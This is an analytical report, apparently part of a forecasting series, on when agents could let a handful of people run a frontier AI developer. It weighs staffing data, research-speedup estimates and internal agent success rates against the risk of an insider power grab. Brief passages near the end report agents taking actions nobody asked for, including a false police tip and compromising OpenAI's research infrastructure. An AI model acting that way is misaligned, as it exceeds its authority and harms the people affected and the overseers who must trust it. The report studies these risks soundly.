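# Forecasting when a handful of people could run a frontier AI developer

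## The work of running a frontier AI developer and who does it now

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ thousands of people and are giving more of their work to agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a series of actions and finish a task. This report is about forecasting when agents could do enough of the work for a handful of people to run such a company. The number of people matters because an insider who wanted to seize power with a developer's models would today need many colleagues to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or raise the alarm. A company run by five people would lack most of that protection.

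A developer also sells, hires, lobbies and files accounts, but its models can keep running without a sales team, for example. The essential part is the technical stack, which includes everything needed to train models, serve them, store their weights and administer security. These four functions differ considerably in how much daily labour they take and how much harm a mistake does.

### The four functions

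Training produces the model weights, the numbers that a model learns. A large run keeps tens of thousands of chips working in step for weeks or months. The chips process a batch of data, combine their results, adjust the weights slightly, then repeat with the next batch. Later stages train the model on conversations and on tasks whose answers a program can check. On an ordinary day, engineers watch a few graphs showing how well the model predicts its data and how fast the chips process it, and start smaller experiments alongside the main run. They also make sure the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy from which the run can restart.

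Training runs restart routinely because the chips depend on one another, and one failed chip can halt the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these visible failures, and only three took much manual work.

Faults that don't crash the run are harder to handle. A chip can return wrong numbers, bad data can spoil the weights, and a bug can make the model slightly worse without anyone noticing for weeks. Infrastructure engineers and researchers decide together whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip some data, or let the run continue. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill came to $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).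 That is about $49 million a day, so a wrong decision that wastes a tenth of the fleet for one day costs something like $5 million.

Serving means running a trained model to answer requests from users or staff. Engineers spread copies of the weights over many groups of machines, send each request to a group with spare capacity, and release new versions to a small share of the traffic first. Traffic surges, machines fail, and occasionally a change that looked harmless causes a widespread outage. In December 2024 OpenAI installed a new monitoring service that overloaded the system managing its servers. OpenAI reported that the overload also locked its engineers out of the controls they needed to undo the change, and that its services were down or badly degraded for about four hours. Site reliability engineers handle failures of this kind, and they work on a rota so that someone is on call at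 every hour.

Serving the public creates work that a crew running a model only for itself could skip. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic has nearly 2,000 customers who each pay it at least $1 million a year, and customers who pay that much expect an answer when the model fails. Anthropic also attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who broke its policies or terms of service, and people or agents have to find those customers.

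Storing the weights probably takes the least labour. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Every serving site needs a copy, so losing the model altogether is unlikely. The daily work is to encrypt the copies, decide which people and programs may read them, and log each access. The main danger is theft. Another is that access gradually spreads, because an engineer who gets permission for one job may keep it for years. Security and storage engineers do this work, and a handful of them could perhaps manage it already. But anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, so the people who can read the weights matter in a power grab far out of proportion to their share of the payroll.

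Security administration determines who can do the company's other work. Administrators open and close accounts, replace the secret keys that programs use to identify themselves, install patches and read alerts, many of them false alarms. A stolen password or a badly set permission can go unnoticed for months, while locking out people who need access stops work at once. Security engineers do this work, along with IT administrators and a small group with the highest privileges. Companies commonly require two people to approve the most sensitive changes, so any crew under that rule needs at least two people, unless the company lets an AI agent count as the second. The people who run security administration can usually change such rules, including those meant to restrain them.

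Developers also rely on people they do not employ. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The cloud firms' technicians therefore do much of the physical repair.

### How many people the developers employ

Anthropic's headcount is the most reliable, since EconoTimes took it from the company's filing for its initial public offering. OpenAI's comes from Fortune (2026), which repeated a Financial Times report that relied on two unnamed people. The 2023 figures for both companies come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. The figures for Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, come from a weaker source, a comparison by the trade site DataCentreNews UK that probably dates from 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge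 fund, does not seem to publish a count, and the press estimates below are too old to rely on.

| Developer | 2023 | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 in February, 770 late in the year | about 4,500 in March 2026, with a plan for about 8,000 by the end of the year | Pasricha; Fortune |
| Anthropic | 85 in January, 300 late in the year | about 5,300 on 30 September 2026 | Pasricha; EconoTimes |
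| Google DeepMind | Google merged two labs to form it that year | about 6,000, probably in 2025 | DataCentreNews UK |
| xAI | founding year | about 900, probably in 2025 | DataCentreNews UK |
| DeepSeek | founding year | under 200 in early 2025 | press estimates |

Anthropic's staff has grown about sixty-fold since the start of 2023. OpenAI's grew twelve-fold between February 2023 and March 2026. Anthropic has kept hiring quickly as its models improved. It had roughly 940 people at the end of 2024, and its staff has doubled about every eight and a half months since then.

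The rows are only roughly comparable. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees work in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. It also warns, in its notes on revenue per employee, that a headcount reported in the press may be months old when published. In 2025, Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* still placed OpenAI and Anthropic well behind Google DeepMind in headcount. If DeepMind has stayed near 6,000, Anthropic has almost caught up. The xAI figure is the most outdated. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026 and an exodus of co-founders followed, according to a shareholder group's letter described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

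The most useful figure here would be how many of these people work on infrastructure and security, but no good public one seems to exist. Job adverts are the nearest substitute. Epoch AI studied the developers' openings and found an increase centred on technical roles that help clients use AI. It also counted 21 openings at OpenAI for work on custom chips and none at Anthropic. Adverts show which roles a company is trying to fill, but not how large its teams already are. Fortune's report on OpenAI's plans is consistent with the adverts, with new hires going mostly into product development, engineering, research and sales. Much of the growth therefore probably has little to do with keeping models running.

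Fast hiring is some evidence against the idea that a few people could soon be enough to run a frontier AI developer. If agents could already replace most of the staff, at least some developers would probably slow their hiring, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic planned to. But a company whose sales are growing very fast will hire even if a dozen people could keep its servers running. Revenue per employee is also poor evidence that few people are needed. Anthropic's rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, close to the $7.2 million of the chip maker Nvidia, but the ratio rises whenever customers buy more, even if no agent has taken over anybody's job. Total headcount is very weak evidence of how few people could keep the technical stack running if they had to.

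### Three targets

A claim that five people could run a developer means little until one knows what they keep going and for how long. Three targets, from easiest to hardest, cover most of the cases that matter:

- *Temporary operation*: keep an existing model running for some weeks.
- *Indefinite operation*: run the whole technical stack with no end date.
- *Frontier training*: do all of that and train the next frontier model as well.

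Temporary operation is the easiest because much of the work can wait. The crew trains no models, and it can turn away customers, put off patches and leave broken machines unrepaired. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the working machines fail each week and nobody replaces them. After six weeks about 94% still work, a loss that a crew serving only itself would barely notice, but after two years only about 35% do.

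A crew that has to run the company indefinitely can't put problems off until someone else returns. Keys and contracts expire, attackers find new holes, and faults that occur only once in three years eventually occur. The crew also can't take its supply of computers for granted. Either side can cancel Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, as Fried notes, and a crew running the company for only six weeks could ignore that risk. This target includes training, but only by methods the company has already mastered, such as refreshing a model with newer data.

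Frontier training also requires research. The crew has to choose a model's data, design and scale before anyone knows which choices are right, and keep pace with rivals that have both agents and thousands of staff. A developer might be able to manage temporary operation with ten people years before it could do frontier training with them.

### The crew and the coalition

The minimum crew is the smallest number of people who could keep a stated set of functions going for a stated time, with agents doing the rest. The minimum coalition is the smallest number of people whose cooperation or silence an insider would need. The two numbers can differ by a lot, although both shrink when agents take over jobs.

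A hypothetical developer needs 20 people to operate indefinitely. Fifteen of them replace chips, pay suppliers, restart failed jobs and do other work that stays the same whatever the leadership is planning. An insider who meant to misuse the models would not have to win them over, or even tell them. The other five would notice the misuse, as would three people who operate nothing, such as a security reviewer, an auditor and a board member who reads the access logs. The minimum crew is therefore 20 and the minimum coalition is eight. If agents took over nearly all of the operating work, so that two people could run the stack, and both would notice misuse, the minimum coalition would be five as long as the three reviewers still did their jobs. That is more than twice the crew.

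Legal control matters for the coalition but hardly at all for the crew. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. So thousands of employees who will never work on the servers still have a say in who controls the company, and the founders' legal power doesn't depend on knowing how to restart a cluster.

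Cutting the crew might therefore leave the coalition much the same, provided that the people who could object keep their access and keep looking. But it could also remove those people without anyone planning it, if the engineers who lose their jobs are the ones who would have noticed something odd.

### What the published forecasts measure

Hardly anyone has estimated when a handful of people could run a frontier developer. The fullest description of the end state is probably *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. In his example, Google runs a million copies of its best engineers, and copies of an AI chief executive replace its 30,000 middle managers. He was 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. But he assumes AI that can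 do basically anything a human can, and he doesn't say when it will arrive. He also doesn't estimate how many people a developer would need during the transition to full automation, which is the period that matters here.

Forecasters predict when AI will automate coding and research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones. The first, the Automated Coder, is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is the point at which the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Much of the evidence for these forecasts comes from time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes at a stated success rate.

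Both milestones compare the value of people with the value of AI, and neither implies a crew size. A company could value its coding agents more than its engineers and still need a hundred engineers to stop the agents' mistakes from taking down its servers. A small crew could therefore become sufficient before or after the Automated Coder arrives. It might be enough for temporary operation before then, because much of the work can wait and software already handles many of the failures. For frontier training, it would more likely become enough after the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, since people would have to hand over both the research and the operations.

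The developers' own plans also concern research. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Being able to run the servers with very few people would be a by-product of such a plan. That ability might arrive early, because agents that can do research can presumably also restart a failed job. It might instead arrive late, because an agent that is wrong one time in twenty can work well as a research assistant but would be dangerous as a system administrator.

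## The case that a handful could be enough from 2027

The closest thing to a published forecast of a five-person frontier developer is the AI Futures Project's estimate of when AI could replace researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. They expect this AI to be able to automate all white-collar work.

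Most work on the technical stack happens at a keyboard. If AI does every keyboard job better than the best specialists, people keep only the jobs that require physical work, a legal signature or someone to give the orders. A developer can run as many copies of an agent as it has chips for, and they can run around the clock, so covering nights and weekends takes no extra people. Agents good enough to do the research could also help reduce the work that still needs a person, for example by writing better repair software. On this view, a developer that automates its research needs to do little else to get by with a tiny crew.

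### Milestones defined by layoffs

The definitions of the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher both use a hypothetical staffing decision. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder in terms of a choice about layoffs.

Both milestones in effect describe staff a company could do without, so they are more useful here than a benchmark score. But a milestone can be met without any company laying anyone off. The definitions also leave out staff who neither write software nor do research, such as the people who hold keys, approve access and deal with suppliers.

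### How the forecasts moved

The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. When the group published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of an intelligence explosion was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By the start of 2026, his median for the Automated Coder alone was late 2029. His median and Eli Lifland's then moved earlier with each update. Brendan Halstead published a first forecast in August.

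| Forecaster | Automated Coder median, early 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | August, 10% and 90% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027, April 2030 |
| Halstead | none | none | January 2029 | January 2027, January 2050 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027, October 2070 |

In April the forecasters extended the trend in AI models' time horizons until it reached the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, measures these horizons on coding tasks. Kokotajlo had set the requirement at three years, meaning that an agent would have to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert three years. He cut it to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The reasoning seems to be that if a model with a far shorter horizon is already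 so useful, a company wouldn't need a model with a three-year horizon to manage without its engineers.

Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings. Kokotajlo thought that horizons were doubling every four months, so on a steady trend this change brings the date forward by about six months. That is a large shift to base on one person's impression of a model. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

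The August forecast therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simplest version of the model assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

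The date depends heavily on the starting uplift. METR's trial with software developers measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, while a staff survey at Anthropic produced an estimate of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. The trial figure is probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed work on which AI helps most.

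Methods based on the leading developer's revenue and on time horizons gave nearly the same dates as the full uplift model, which gave Kokotajlo some confidence. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have subconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown flaws in the model, as he had done with an earlier model that now looks too optimistic. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a negotiated slowdown would make them too early even if the modelling is right.

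### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The forecasters changed their minds in November mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

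METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

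The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. A forecast about frontier developers in general should give the 1.4 estimate some weight.

METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. The guess needs strong support, because a new way of training models can apparently nearly double the pace of progress by itself. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared, and AI was doing little AI research then. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's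 doubling comes on top of that earlier speedup.

Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

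Anthropic's private numbers support the same conclusion as METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

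Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2026 AI still needed people's help to contribute anything major to the core steps of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life" that this might soon change. This is METR's most important finding for the size of a crew. Anthropic's researchers had become much faster, but the company still needed them.

### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Anthropic has also published data on how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share alongside how well people oversee agents and how a company divides its compute. Campbell (2026) reported the first result in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extended the company's graph and found Claude leading internal research by mid-2027,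 with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. But Claude probably led the easier tasks first, so the remaining three quarters may take longer than a straight-line projection implies.

Code output has grown faster still. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into production, according to The Decoder. Research output does not necessarily grow as much as code output, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate one from the other. In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher's total output is multiplied by *M* to the power *β*, where *M* is the growth factor for code and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *M* is 8 and *β* is one half, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

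The model assumes that AI helps only with code. It also treats each new line as equal in usefulness to an old one, which is doubtful. If AI needs 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, and speeds up routine code more than critical code, Kwa's estimate drops to about 2. Researchers may also be producing tools and checks that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's final estimate was about 2.5.

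In November, Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI now makes each researcher roughly ten times as fast, a much larger number reached by working backwards from METR's doubling. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If AI affects only the algorithms, they must improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so keeping up the pace requires a still larger speedup.

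Anthropic's staff informally report a labour speedup of about 12 times. This is close to the estimate of 10, but the match is limited evidence because self-reports about AI have a poor record. In an earlier METR study, as Kwa recalls, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Kwa also cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that doubling the pace of research requires only a 3.5-fold speedup of labour. The same doubling could therefore imply a labour speedup of anywhere from 3.5 to 10 times, depending mostly on how quickly good ideas run out.

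Even at the high figure, a developer would need more than a handful of people. Suppose it has 500 researchers and AI makes each of them ten times as fast. Fifty of them could then do the research that all 500 did before. Cotra thinks a tenfold speedup is worth more than having ten times as many people, because people on large teams get in each other's way. If so, perhaps 30 would be enough. The company would also need its operations and security staff, unless AI had taken over their work.

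### The November methods, one by one

The AI Futures Project turned this evidence into dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

One method assumes that AI's *research taste*, its skill at judging which experiments are worth running, will keep improving linearly at its recent pace. It gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs. Some direct evidence shows this skill improving. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is weak support for a forecast about the best researchers in the world, because the rise covers only five months and the test used points chosen because they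 were hard for people.

Another method extrapolates the *labour uplift* that staff report, meaning how much more they think they get done with AI, and gives mid-2028. The forecasters suspect the self-reports are too high but an exponential curve is too cautious. Extrapolating Anthropic's *task-automation levels* gives late 2027. None of the three methods accounts for AI further speeding up its own development, so all three dates are too late if that feedback is strong.

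A fourth calculation uses the *uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the factor by which each extra point multiplies the speedup of software research. This factor has grown recently, and the forecasters extend that growth in a straight line. If the self-reported uplift is accurate, they get December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all of today's speedup came within twelve months, so the growth is steeper and the date becomes July 2027. They also cite a toy model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if AI can keep improving itself through software alone. That would put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

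The earliest date comes from the *filtered model*. The AI Futures Project's full model simulates many futures, each with different assumptions. The forecasters estimated from METR's report that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. They kept only the simulations with a speedup of that size in November 2026, and half of those reach the Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

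February 2027 deserves little weight by itself. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7 speedup by November, so the simulations that remain after filtering come from its far tail. Filtering works well when a model is sound and only its inputs are uncertain. If the model left something out, the remaining simulations match the new number for the wrong reasons, and their later course is weak evidence of what will happen. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

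All the dates except the filtered model's fall between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is good evidence that the recent trend will reach the milestone soon if it holds, but much weaker evidence that it will hold. The methods rely heavily on data from one company, and two of them use self-reported uplift. If Anthropic's staff are overestimating how much AI helps, or the recent burst came from something that won't continue, several of the dates would move later together.

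### From replacing researchers to running the stack

Even if the forecasters are right about a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, concluding that a handful of people could run a frontier AI developer requires several more premises, some much weaker than others.

The safest assumption is that skill at research carries over to operations. Anthropic divides model building into research and engineering, and counts setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering. Its figures on automation therefore probably cover some of the work of keeping the stack running. An agent that can design an experiment to run on thousands of chips should also be able to find out why one of them returns wrong numbers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would have these skills by definition, although the forecasters give it only about even odds of arriving before 2028.

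It is less clear that AI alone would be good enough. The milestone only requires AI without people to beat people without AI, not to match the two working together. Suppose that the best human team without AI produces 10 units of research a month, AI without people produces 12, and the two together produce 40. The milestone would have been reached, but a company that dismissed its researchers would lose 70% of its research output. That loss could ruin a crew attempting frontier training against rivals that kept their staff, but it wouldn't matter to a crew that only had to keep an existing model running for six weeks, because that crew does no research.

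A very small crew also needs AI to take over the last few awkward tasks. In the AI Futures Project's full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually does them all. The forecasters chose that ceiling because they think it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding tasks for ever. They are probably right about the long run, but the size of a crew depends on how long AI takes to learn the last 1% of tasks, and there is no data yet on that part of the curve.

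Anthropic seems to expect that companies will still need more than a handful of people. According to gentic.news, the future it considers most likely has 100-person firms doing the work of 10,000 or more, with people still setting the direction. At that ratio, Anthropic's 5,300 employees would become 53, still about ten times a crew of five.

The agents run on the same stack they are meant to repair, so they also have to keep working during its failures. In the December 2024 outage, OpenAI's engineers lost access to their own controls, and agents running on the affected servers might have gone down too. A tiny crew could keep a separate group of machines, with its own copy of the model, ready to repair the main system. This seems feasible, but someone has to build the backup before an outage and know how to start it by hand.

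One of the weakest premises is that agents will have enough authority. A crew can be tiny only if agents hold the passwords and act without waiting for approval, and today's agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes an Anthropic report on such actions, which included a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a homicide and incomplete visa applications on a government website. Few companies would give agents like these free use of the keys to the model weights. An insider planning to seize power might accept the risk, though, so a crew could become small enough for a power grab before any responsible company would choose to run that way.

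The weakest premise seems to be that agents' mistakes would be rare and mild enough. Nearly all the November evidence concerns research, where a bad experiment wastes some compute and the next one can correct it. An agent that deletes the wrong key or sends a faulty update to every server does its damage at once, and the faster agents work, the further the mistake spreads before a person notices. METR's doubling covers well-specified tasks, but many tasks in security administration are poorly specified, such as deciding whether a strange login belongs to a thief or to a colleague on holiday.

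A crew that needs only a few weeks can stop making changes to the system, which removes most of the chances for a disastrous mistake, and it doesn't need a Superhuman AI Researcher. Temporary operation by a handful of people in 2027 is therefore plausible even if AI masters research a year or two later than forecast. Indefinite operation is riskier because rare mistakes have time to happen. Five people could train the next frontier model in 2027 only if nearly every premise held.

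## The case that real work lags the charts by years

Most of the evidence for 2027 shows how much faster people work when agents help them. An engineer can be ten times as productive with an agent and still have to check on it every half hour, but a crew of five would have to let its agents do most of the work unsupervised. The more relevant figure is how often agents finish real work at an AI developer without help. Outsiders had almost no data on this until the autumn of 2026.

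The data that OpenAI and Google have since published support a much slower forecast. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is full of missing context and unclear goals. Judging by benchmarks, the best agents should be reliable on tasks that take several hours. On the companies' own work, they seem to be reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes, and that length appears to be rising slowly. If so, anyone who uses benchmark trends to predict when a small crew could run a frontier developer will be years too early.

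### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

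These are tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually gave to their agents. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, so some of the tasks probably belong to the technical stack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post with the same main title, describes how the company measured success. It sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison.

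This way of scoring probably overstates how well the agents perform. A classifier can count a job as finished because the agent's final message sounds confident, and excluding uncertain cases skews the sample towards tasks with clear results, which agents tend to do best. The scoring can also understate performance, because a success counts as assisted when a researcher interrupts the agent to save ten minutes, even if the agent would have succeeded alone.

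Agents do considerably better with help. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also said in that post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. This claim is compatible with the low unassisted rates because a supervised intern can be very useful, but a crew of five has hardly anyone to do the supervising.

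A success rate also leaves out how bad the failures are, since it counts an agent that disrupts its developer's research the same as one that gives up on a task. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

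### Minutes against hours

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal results with the benchmark trend, using time horizons at 80% success. METR doesn't have a firm measurement for every recent model, so forecasters estimate the missing horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam, a technology writer, finds that these estimates are 33 times the horizons from OpenAI's internal results and 41 times those from Google's for the same models.

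He also compares the internal horizons with the 26.7-hour estimate for the best model available on 1 September. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so those horizons are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because the larger ones partly reflect a comparison between different models. The smaller ratios imply benchmark-based horizons of a little over six hours.

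OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on the 12-minute figure. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task's length doubles. On a log scale, the midpoints of OpenAI's two task-length bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the odds of success were 0.85 to 1 in the shorter band and 0.54 to 1 in the longer one, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by about 0.63. Starting from 2.8 hours, the length must be halved about 3.4 times to reach an 80% success rate, or odds of 4 to 1, which gives a task length of 16 minutes.

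| OpenAI's agents without human help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Horizon at 50% success, from the fit | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Horizon at 80% success, from the fit | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

So Naam's figure looks about right, but the check is rough because it extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, which magnifies small errors. The horizon would be 24 minutes if the October rate for the longer band were 33%, and about 10 minutes if it were 37%.

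Google's figure of 9 minutes deserves less weight because it rests on Naam's reading of the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which was updated on 13 October according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Naam also considers OpenAI's disclosures more detailed than Google's. The low figure doesn't seem to come from a weak model, since Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

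### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured. METR uses the time a person takes, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, compares that person to a new hire or a freelancer who knows little about the project. OpenAI's tasks come from people who know their projects well. If such a person needs half an hour for something that takes a newcomer two hours, OpenAI's figure should be compared with a quarter of the benchmark horizon, which reduces the 33-fold gap to about eightfold. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. By that standard, a 33-fold gap is unsurprising, and it is a mistake to read METR's chart as a measure of all work.

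In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections from critics. One is that some of the tasks may have been impossible, because the idea behind an experiment was bad or the data didn't exist. If one task in five were impossible, an agent that completed all the others would only just reach the 80% success rate used for an 80% horizon. Correcting OpenAI's October rates on that assumption raises the fitted horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, which is a big change but less than a factor of three.

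Another is that the capabilities index may predict time horizons poorly, since a model can earn a high score on it through mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Direct measurements avoid this problem. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026. Even that older and more conservative figure is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

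Direct measurements have problems too. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted attempts with flagged behaviour as failures, 71 hours when it dropped them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these results robust. The choice of scoring rule alone changed the result 24-fold, nearly as much as the gap Naam wants to explain.

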